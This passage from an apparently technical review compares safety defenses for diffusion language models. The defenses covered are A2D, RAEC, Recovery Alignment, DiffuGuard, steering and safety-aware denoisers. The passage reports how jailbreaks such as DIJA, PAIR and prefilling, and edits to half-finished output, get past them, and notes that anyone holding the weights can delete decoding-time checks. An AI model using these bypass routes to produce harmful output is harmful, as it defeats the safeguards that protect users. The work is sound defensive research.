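A failure that is rare in ordinary use may be easy to reach on purpose. Suppose A2D fails on one canvas in 10,000. If failures are independent and equally likely on each canvas, a generation with 128 steps, each with its own canvas, will meet at least one failure about 1.3% of the time. A tester who ran 160 requests would see about two such generations. An attacker who can choose the canvas needs to find only one on which A2D fails and can then use it every time.

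Operators can test for ordinary variation by rerunning the safety tests whenever they change the decoding program, including its block length and its treatment of [EOS]. Good results are very weak evidence that the defense will withstand deliberate interference, no matter how many decoders the operator tries.

A user who can only send requests may still benefit from a weakness that the operator introduced by accident, for example if the operator suppressed [EOS] to get longer answers. Even an operator with no reason to fear outside interference therefore has to check its own decoding program.

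### Changing the commitment rule

The decoding program can also make a model safer. Wang and colleagues designed Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), a commitment rule that leaves the model's weights unchanged. RAEC is meant to catch refusal signals that would otherwise be lost during decoding. These signals appeared in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers but led to a committed refusal token in only 4.1%. For Dream, the figures were 96% and 2.0%.

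Wang and colleagues identified refusal words by comparing each tuned model with its base version on harmful requests and looking for tokens that tuning had made more likely in the early steps. They removed tokens that were also common in answers to harmless programming problems. The resulting lists include "sorry", "cannot" and "unable". They also made a short list of words that typically begin a compliant answer.

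At each early step, RAEC adds up the probabilities of the refusal words at a given position to get m_ref, and those of the compliant words to get m_cmp. It then checks two conditions:

$$m_{\text{ref}} \ge \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_{\text{ref}} \ge m_{\text{cmp}} + \delta$$

One of the refusal words must also be among the ten most likely tokens. If all the conditions hold for three steps in a row, the program commits the most likely refusal word. It does this only in the first eight steps and the first eight positions, and at most twice per answer.

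The thresholds are very low. For LLaDA, τ is 0.00589 and δ is 0.001. Suppose the refusal words at some position have a combined probability of 0.02, the compliant words have 0.01, and an unrelated word has 0.40. Ordinary decoding would choose the unrelated word. After three such steps, RAEC would choose a refusal word, even though it is at most one-twentieth as likely.

These are the attack success rates with the ordinary rule and with RAEC, in percent:

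| Test | LLaDA | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests, StrongREJECT | 1.3 → 1.6 | 1.9 → 0.0 |
| Plain requests, JailbreakBench | 1.0 → 0.0 | 2.0 → 0.0 |
| Plain requests, HarmBench | 28.8 → 23.3 | 10.0 → 5.3 |
| DIJA, StrongREJECT | 8.6 → 6.7 | 3.8 → 1.0 |
| DIJA, JailbreakBench | 8.0 → 6.0 | 5.0 → 3.0 |
| DIJA, HarmBench | 40.5 → 34.0 | 26.5 → 12.8 |

RAEC helped modestly on LLaDA and more on Dream, where it halved DIJA's success rate on HarmBench. The slight rise on StrongREJECT probably reflects one request. PAIR's success rate on LLaDA fell from 48% to 36%. RAEC barely affected ordinary ability, lowering mathematics and news classification scores by at most half a point.

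Two people also read LLaDA's answers to the DIJA attacks on JailbreakBench. They judged 14% and 12% of the answers harmful under the ordinary rule, and 7% and 8% under RAEC. The automatic judge had found a drop from 8% to 6%, so it may have understated both the harm and the improvement. But with about 100 requests, each of these differences is only a few answers. The same caution applies to the tests of RAEC's settings, where success rates mostly ranged from 5% to 9%.

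RAEC is much less effective than placing a whole refusal sentence at the start of the canvas, which reduced the success rate from 86.3% to 7.7% on base LLaDA and from 66.5% to 10.9% on base Dream. But that sentence is not a usable defense, because the program would have to add it to harmless requests too. RAEC has to wait for a signal from the model, and it commits two words at most. A refusal word also doesn't guarantee a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a tuned model apologized, reached a compliant phrase the researchers had placed on the canvas, and then gave harmful instructions.

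This study does not show whether RAEC would work better or worse than A2D. Its results are not comparable with those of Jeung and colleagues, because DIJA succeeded on 40.5% of HarmBench requests to untreated LLaDA in this study and on 82.9% in theirs. Wang and colleagues also did not try RAEC on a model with A2D. The combination might do little without changes, since RAEC checks for words such as "sorry" and an A2D model refuses by outputting [EOS].

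### What a silent stop leaves behind

A written refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" stays on the canvas, where it affects later predictions and makes the model more likely to keep refusing. The experiment with the fixed refusal sentence suggests that this effect can be strong even in base models, which had no refusal training.

A2D's refusal leaves only end tokens on the canvas. If nothing disturbs generation, they tend to spread until they fill it. But in ordinary training data, a run of [EOS] follows short answers on every subject, so it indicates the answer's length and hardly anything about whether the request was acceptable. If something does disturb generation, the canvas may contain less to steer the model back toward refusing.

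Wang and colleagues never compared a refusal sentence with a run of [EOS] of the same length, so their results don't establish this weakness, though it is plausible. In their experiments, refusals that came late in generation or far along the canvas also protected the base models much less. A written refusal might therefore add little protection late in an answer, where A2D's ability to stop is most useful.

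A direct test would be to train two copies of LLaDA on the same harmful answers, one to fill the gaps with [EOS] and the other to fill them with parts of a written refusal, and then compare how they behave when generation is disturbed. Without this comparison, we can't separate the effect of using [EOS] from the effect of the training data.

### Interference with an A2D model

*Re-Mask and Redirect* reported in April 2026 that interfering with generation succeeded on 89.9% of requests to LLaDA trained with A2D, compared with 76.1% for the untreated model. The test used 159 HarmBench requests, so the difference is 22 requests. The 95% Wilson intervals, about 84% to 94% and 69% to 82%, don't overlap, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the gap.

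However, they don't cover differences between training runs, and the comparison involves only one A2D model. The paper's author trained it with the official code and settings but did not report whether it resisted DIJA as well as the original. This matters because another group's version of A2D behaved quite differently from the published one. The comparison also covers only one form of the interference. Another form succeeded against the untreated model 95.0% of the time, but the paper gives no corresponding figure for A2D, which might have done equally badly.

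The paper attributes the higher rate to A2D's silent refusals, which leave less text on the canvas to counteract the interference. That fits Wang and colleagues' findings, but no control experiment isolates this cause. The additional fine-tuning may also have weakened the written refusals LLaDA had learned earlier. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning LLaDA only on safe answers made it much more likely to comply with fixed harmful prompts, and A2D's training includes safe answers of the same kind. If those answers have a similar effect in A2D, [EOS] would normally hide it until someone interfered with generation.

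For the most part, this finding matters little for open weights, because anyone with that much access could retrain the model instead, and a short fine-tuning run would probably undo A2D. An attacker who can already succeed on 76% of requests to the untreated model also gains little from a rate of 90%. The finding is mainly a reason not to count A2D as protection against people who run the model themselves.

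The reply is weaker in other cases. Retraining takes data, suitable hardware and some skill, while interfering with generation may take much less. More importantly, some people can interfere with generation without having access to the weights. A company could keep its weights private and still let customers choose decoding settings or edit unfinished text. For such a company, the possibility that A2D makes interference easier is a drawback to weigh against the near elimination of DIJA and prefilling. A company doesn't face that drawback if its customers can only send text and its own decoding program stops at the end token.

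## Protecting the generation process as well as the output

A2D changes a model's predictions and relies on the decoding program to act on them. Several other defenses for diffusion models also deal with half-finished output. Recovery Alignment trains the model, as A2D does. The others change the decoding program and leave the weights alone: DiffuGuard, adaptive steering and remasking, the Safety-Aware Denoiser, its successor SADDER, and Wang and colleagues' commitment rule, RAEC.

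### Recovery Alignment

Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) point out in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* that ordinary safety training starts every answer from a blank sequence. Recovery Alignment instead starts from a sequence that already contains harmful words.

The training code takes a harmful question and a harmful answer from BeaverTails. It leaves about as many tokens visible as t steps of generation would have filled, and masks the rest. The model then completes the answer with its usual decoding program. A reward model, which is a separate network that scores answers for safety and usefulness, rates the result. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

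$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(c, x_T)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad x_t \sim m_t(\cdot \mid y), \quad x_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x_t)$$

where c is the question, y the harmful answer, m_t the random masking, x_t the contaminated canvas, x_T the finished answer and R its score.

Yamabe and Sakuma raise t steadily during training, because a model that starts training on heavily contaminated canvases rarely writes a safe answer it could learn from. If t rises from 0 to 32 over 2,500 updates, for example, it reaches 8 after 625. Drawing t at random worked less well, and keeping it at its maximum worked badly. When the maximum was too high, the model learned to write meaningless text that still scored well.

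They tested the method on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with 128 positions, 128 steps and GPT-4o as the judge. In the rows for edited output below, the tester put part of a harmful answer on the canvas at the given step and then let the program run normally. These are the attack success rates on LLaDA, in percent:

| Attack | Untreated | MOSA | Same reward training from a blank canvas | Recovery Alignment |
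| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output edited at step 1 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Output edited at step 16 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Output edited at step 32 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| GCG, adapted to diffusion models | 58.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The last two columns differ only in the starting canvas, so most of the protection against edited output comes from the contaminated canvases rather than the reward model. The method works best when the test most resembles the training. DIJA also puts harmful text on the canvas, but arranges it differently and still succeeds on more than a third of requests.

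The improvement against PAIR is more surprising, since PAIR never alters the canvas. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any successful attack must at some point produce harmful words, and that the trained model then has another chance to return to a safe response. ReNeLLM's disguised requests lead to harmful text that is harder to recognize, which would explain why the training has little effect on them.

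Recovery Alignment doesn't increase generation time. After training, LLaDA's average over eleven ability tests rose from 52.2% to 52.6%, but its score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, a loss of eight problems out of 164. None of the eleven tests measures over-refusal. How well the method works depends on the starting model. On MMaDA, a diffusion model that complied with 80% of plain harmful requests before training, DIJA still succeeded 70.0% of the time afterwards.

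### A written answer or a silent stop

Recovery Alignment and A2D both train on partly masked harmful answers from BeaverTails, but they teach the model to fill the gaps differently. In the masked answer w₁ ___ w₃ ___ ___ w₆, A2D trains the model to predict [EOS] in all three gaps, while Recovery Alignment trains it to find words that make w₁, w₃ and w₆ part of a safe answer.

The second task gets harder as harmful words accumulate. Yamabe and Sakuma attribute the 50.7% at step 32, when a quarter of the canvas is already full, to this. [EOS] doesn't have to fit the words around it, so A2D can use the same target on every canvas and needs no schedule. This may be why A2D did so much better against DIJA. In tests by Jeung and colleagues, DIJA succeeded on 1.3% of requests to LLaDA with A2D. The two groups used different requests and answer lengths, but their untreated rates were similar (82.9%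 and 92.0%), so these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

A written refusal has its own advantages. The user learns that the model has declined, the refusal words stay on the canvas, and the model can still refuse if an operator suppresses [EOS].

Training for a written answer takes more computation than A2D. If the code uses the same 128 steps as the tests, completing one answer from step 16 takes 112 passes through the model before any update, whereas A2D needs a single pass to make its predictions.

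Yamabe and Sakuma compare their method with refusal training, preference training and MOSA, but not with A2D. Their test of edited output would be useful for A2D, because the program runs normally after the edit and [EOS] remains available. A2D might well pass it, since its training data contain very similar canvases.

### DiffuGuard

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, trace part of the problem to the rule that commits the most confident predictions first. During a jailbreak, LLaDA can favor a refusal word at one position and a compliant word at another, and the rule picks whichever has the higher probability. DiffuGuard adds an element of chance. At step n of N, it ranks each position by

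$$(1-\alpha_n)\,p_i + \alpha_n R_i \qquad \text{where} \quad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

Here p_i is the probability of the top token at position i, R_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and α₀ sets the initial amount of noise.

Suppose α₀ is 0.3, the compliant word has a probability of 0.9 and the refusal word 0.7. In the first step, their scores are 0.63 + 0.3R₁ and 0.49 + 0.3R₂, so the refusal word scores higher about 14% of the time. Halfway through, α has fallen to 0.15 and the refusal word can no longer score higher.

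The noise fades because it damages the text. Committing positions entirely at random reduced the success rate of a set of ready-made jailbreak requests against LLaDA from 24.0% to 20.7%, but also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 74.7% to 63.9%. With fading noise, the jailbreak success rate was 21.0% and the GSM8K score was 71.7%.

DiffuGuard then checks the first block of the answer. It computes the model's average hidden state for the plain request, h₀, and for the full input with the attacker's additions, h₁, and measures the angle between them:

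$$SD = 1 - \frac{h_0 \cdot h_1}{\lVert h_0\rVert\,\lVert h_1\rVert}$$

The result is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as the additions change how the model processes the request. If it exceeds a threshold, the program masks a random share of the block again and fills each masked position with a different token than before. The operator needs the request without the attacker's additions to run this check, and they may be difficult to remove when the attacker has mixed them into the request.

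On AdvBench requests, DiffuGuard cut DIJA's success rate from 98.7% to 51.9% on LLaDA and from 99.2% to 6.9% on Dream. On LLaDA, nearly all of this protection came from the repair, since DIJA succeeded 98.1% of the time without it. Averaged over four models and six tests, DiffuGuard alone cut the attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered it to 14.7%, which is the paper's headline figure. Li and colleagues report a negligible loss of speed with DiffuGuard.

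Two other groups found much less benefit. Lee and colleagues tested DIJA with HarmBench requests and found that its success rate fell from 86.4% to 78.1% on LLaDA but rose from 46.5% to 64.3% on Dream. About 84% of Dream's answers in that test were broken, meaning they were empty, repeated the same token or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers.

*The Tokens Strike Back* reports a similar problem. Adding DiffuGuard to Dream lowered the success rate of DIJA attacks from 82.0% to 33.3% according to one judge, but raised it from 80.7% to 84.0% according to another. The perplexity of the answers, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, rose from 11 to 537. Text that improbable is usually garbled, so the first judge may have counted many answers as failed attacks because they made little sense.

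The same paper also tested a version of the repair that could change only the positions the attacker left blank. With this restriction, the first judge's figure was 69.3% instead of 33.3%. The two versions also used different thresholds, but much of the apparent protection seems to come from overwriting the attacker's text. Overwriting is acceptable for a service that never lets users write part of an answer, but a service that offers infilling can't do it freely because its users expect their text to stay unchanged.

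### Adaptive steering and remasking

Lee and colleagues also check the first block, but they begin to intervene earlier by changing the model's hidden states as it writes. They first compare hidden states for harmful and harmless inputs to find a direction that separates the two. At each step, the program measures how far the average hidden state of the committed tokens lies along that direction. From this score, s_t, it computes a strength between 0 and 1:

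$$g_t = \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s_t - \tau}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

Suppose the threshold τ is 7 and the width δ is 2. A score of 6 gives no steering, 8 gives half strength, and 9 or more gives full strength. The program adds a vector of that strength to the hidden state at every masked position. The vector points from compliant answers toward refusals, which makes the next predictions more likely to form a refusal.

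Once the model has generated the first 32 tokens, a small classifier uses the hidden states to estimate whether the answer is unsafe. If it flags the answer, the program masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model tries again with the steering still on. Masking most of the prompt removes much of the attacker's text, but after a false alarm it also removes most of a harmless user's question.

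On HarmBench requests to LLaDA, the success rate of attaching a fixed jailbreak text to the request fell from 51.2% to 2.4%. The success rate of rewriting requests to be persuasive fell from 13.6% to 8.1%, and that of DIJA fell from 86.4% to 64.1%. On Dream, DIJA's success rate hardly changed, from 46.5% to 44.5%.

The method took 19.5% more computation than undefended generation on one set of attacks. Checking every block raised this to 39.4%, but DIJA's success rate, as scored by one of the two judges, fell only from 59.3% to 52.6%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose slightly on LLaDA and fell from 33% to 24% on Dream. LLaDA lost some accuracy on GSM8K.

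Given one harmful and one harmless state from LLaDA, the classifier gave the harmful one the higher score 98.8% of the time. If it is similarly accurate during DIJA attacks, most of the remaining failures must come from the second attempt at an answer. In that case, returning a fixed refusal whenever the classifier flags a state would stop many more attacks, but it would also refuse harmless requests flagged by mistake. Lee and colleagues don't report testing this simpler rule.

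The second attempt worked better when it came early. On Dream, the DIJA attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through the answer and 76% when it came at the end. If the program gave a fixed refusal instead of trying again, it could wait for more evidence, provided it hadn't yet shown the answer to the user.

### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

Another way to steer a model is to give it examples of what to avoid. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) does this by subtracting unsafe predictions from the model's own.

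The idea starts from an exact identity. Suppose that a share u of the training texts that could complete the current canvas is unsafe. The model's prediction p for a gap is then a mixture of what the safe texts predict, p_s, and what the unsafe ones predict, p_u:

$$p = (1-u)\,p_s + u\,p_u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_s = p + \frac{u}{1-u}\,(p - p_u)$$

If u is one third and a word has a probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.9 under the unsafe texts, the safe prediction is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9), or 0.45. The ideal version of A2D moves the unsafe share to [EOS], which stops the answer, whereas the program here removes that share and the model goes on to write something safe.

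In practice, u and p_u are unknown, so the program estimates p_u from a stored set of unsafe texts. A set of 500 to 1,000 is enough. At each early step, the program compares the canvas with every stored text, position by position, and averages the stored texts' tokens, giving more weight to closer matches. It replaces most of the formula for u/(1 − u) with a strength set by hand. It also applies the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities, because subtracting from the probabilities directly could make some of them negative.

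These approximations break the guarantee, and Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "not a safety certificate". Comparing by position is a particular weakness, because a stored text that expresses the same idea in other words, or starts a few positions later, would barely match the canvas.

The results depend heavily on the attack. On LLaDA, the method reduced the success rate of PAD, another attack that supplies parts of the answer, from 45.6% to 29.6%, but reduced DIJA's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. Adding the method to DiffuGuard had a similar effect, lowering PAD's rate from 46.4% to 30.2% and DIJA's from 51.7% to 50.9%. These are the best results from the settings Yusuf and colleagues tried, so a new test would probably show somewhat less protection.

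When the attacker controlled only the request, the method had the side effect of cutting LLaDA's refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the share of harmful answers barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. About four answers in five were therefore no longer recognizable refusals, yet the judge didn't consider them harmful. They could be safe and helpful, off topic or nearly empty, and an operator would have to read them to find out.

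### Directional embedding-based revision

SADDER, which *The Tokens Strike Back* introduced in October 2026, applies the same correction only where it seems necessary. The name stands for Safety-Aware Denoising with Directional Embedding-based Revision. The researchers first average the model's hidden states over a set of harmful answers and over a set of safe ones. During generation, the program corrects a masked position only if its hidden state h is closer to the harmful average. With m as the midpoint between the averages and v as the direction from safe to harmful, the condition is

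$$(h - m)\cdot v > 0$$

If hidden states were single numbers, with a harmful average of 4 and a safe average of 0, the midpoint would be 2. The program would correct a position at 3 and leave one at 1.5 alone.

This selectivity mainly protects ordinary text. When given toxic openings to continue, the base version of LLaDA wrote unsafe text 38.6% of the time without a defense, 32.4% with the original method and 29.4% with SADDER. On harmless openings, the original method raised perplexity from 17.5 to 30.0, while SADDER raised it only to 18.4. Neither needed extra passes through the model. A much simpler approach, generating eight continuations and keeping the one that scored best, lowered the unsafe rate to 19.0% but took eight times as many passes.

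SADDER gave little protection against DIJA. On Dream, DIJA's success rate fell from 82.0% to 77.7% according to one judge and rose from 80.7% to 81.7% according to the other. A variant that also corrects every masked position in the early steps did better against PAD, reducing its success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%. It also cut Dream's refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 55.5% to 17.9%. However, the share of harmful answers to XSTest's unsafe questions rose from zero to 6.9%, so refusals may have dropped partly because the model became less cautious in general.

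### Using these methods with A2D

None of the five papers compares its method with A2D or applies it to a model trained with A2D. Combining them is appealing because the decoding program could catch cases that the training misses, but the two may interfere with each other.

DiffuGuard is the clearest example. Suppose a DIJA attacker supplies harmful text with gaps, and a model with A2D fills the gaps with [EOS]. DiffuGuard's check uses hidden states from the first step, which reflect the attacker's text, so it may trigger a repair even though the model has already stopped. The repair masks some of those gaps again and bans the token that was there, [EOS]. The model must then fill them with other tokens, which A2D's training does nothing to make safe. An operator using both defenses would have to exempt [EOS] from the ban.

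The Safety-Aware Denoiser should be easier to combine with A2D. It ignores end tokens in its stored texts, so its correction raises the probability of [EOS] along with that of other tokens that are rare in those texts. This would support A2D's refusals but could also cut short more harmless answers. The steering directions and classifiers in the other two methods come from models without A2D. Since A2D changes the hidden states, an operator would need to recompute the directions and retrain the classifiers.

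A fair test would compare four versions of a model on the same requests: untreated, with A2D, with the second defense, and with both. It should also report perplexity and the number of empty answers, given what happened when other groups tested DiffuGuard.

### Models that can revise committed text

All of the repairs above reopen text that LLaDA and Dream would normally leave in place. LLaDA2.1 and DiffusionGemma can revise their own text without an added defense, so A2D can't depend on their committed tokens staying unchanged.

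LLaDA2.1 has one threshold for filling a blank and another for replacing a token, and the operator can change both. In Bie and colleagues' Speedy Mode, the 100-billion-parameter version fills blanks at lower confidence and relies on later edits to correct mistakes. It produces 5.9 tokens per pass, compared with 3.6 in Quality Mode, and its average benchmark score is about one point lower. *Targeted Remasking* explains that the program never edits the prompt and freezes each block once it is finished, so editing normally reaches only the current block. Bie and colleagues also offer an option that lets the model return to earlier blocks.

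DiffusionGemma can revise any position on its 256-token canvas, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* says that if the model's confidence in a token drops during a pass, the program can replace that token with noise and choose again.

The ability to revise could help a model recover from a harmful opening, but revision targets text that looks improbable. In a fluent harmful answer, the word already there will often be the model's first choice, so nothing would trigger LLaDA2.1 to replace it. Training the editor on random errors, which Yao describes, doesn't address this. None of the 33 benchmarks that Bie and colleagues used tests resistance to harmful requests.

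Developers would also have to adapt A2D to these models. For LLaDA2.1, they could train the editor on complete harmful answers, with [EOS] as the target for words that are already visible, so that the model learns to erase harmful text as well as to stop generating it. DiffusionGemma has no masked positions, so a version of A2D for it might have to set [EOS] as the target at every position of a noisy harmful answer.

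Some evidence suggests that steering can work on models of this kind. *The Tokens Strike Back* also tested two models, UDLM and Duo, that start from random tokens like DiffusionGemma. In these models the program could correct every position at every step, whereas in LLaDA it has to correct a token before that token is committed. On UDLM, SADDER reduced unsafe continuations of toxic openings from 68.5% to 45.9%. On Duo, correcting every position worked better than correcting only the risky ones. Neither test included jailbreaks, so they don't show how such a model would respond to an attacker who supplies part of the answer.

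### Who can switch a defense off

In a hosted service, users send text to the operator's computers, where the operator's program generates the answer. If that program checks and repairs the first block of every answer, users can't remove the check, though they may find a request that gets past it.

Someone who runs a copy of the model also controls the decoding program, so they can delete the check, ignore its result or use a standard program that never contained it. This takes no skill and may not even be deliberate, because a person who downloads only the weights doesn't get the defense. It doesn't take unusual equipment either, since O'Donoghue and Flennerhag say that a compressed version of DiffusionGemma fits within 18 gigabytes of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card. Alarms based on the model's own signals, such as the probability of [EOS], can be bypassed in the same way, because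 the decoding program has to act on them.

Training, by contrast, changes the weights, so its effects stay with the model wherever it is copied. They last until the owner retrains the model or interferes with generation more than the training prepared it to handle.

| Who | What they control | Defenses in the weights: A2D and Recovery Alignment | Defenses in the decoding program: DiffuGuard, adaptive steering and remasking, the Safety-Aware Denoiser, SADDER and RAEC |
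| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User who can only send requests | The request | Apply, though disguised requests sometimes succeed | Apply |
| User who can also write part of the answer | The request and some of the text on the canvas | Apply, with the best results for A2D | Apply, but a repair may overwrite text the user wants to keep |
| User who can change decoding settings or edit half-finished output | Part of the generation process | Recovery Alignment resists light editing; A2D may fail | Apply only if the user can't turn them off or undo their changes |
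| Operator of a hosted service | The decoding program, and usually the weights | Apply unless the operator's own settings weaken them | Apply for as long as the operator runs them |
| Anyone who holds the weights | Everything | Apply until the holder retrains the model or interferes heavily with generation | Apply only if the holder chooses to run them |
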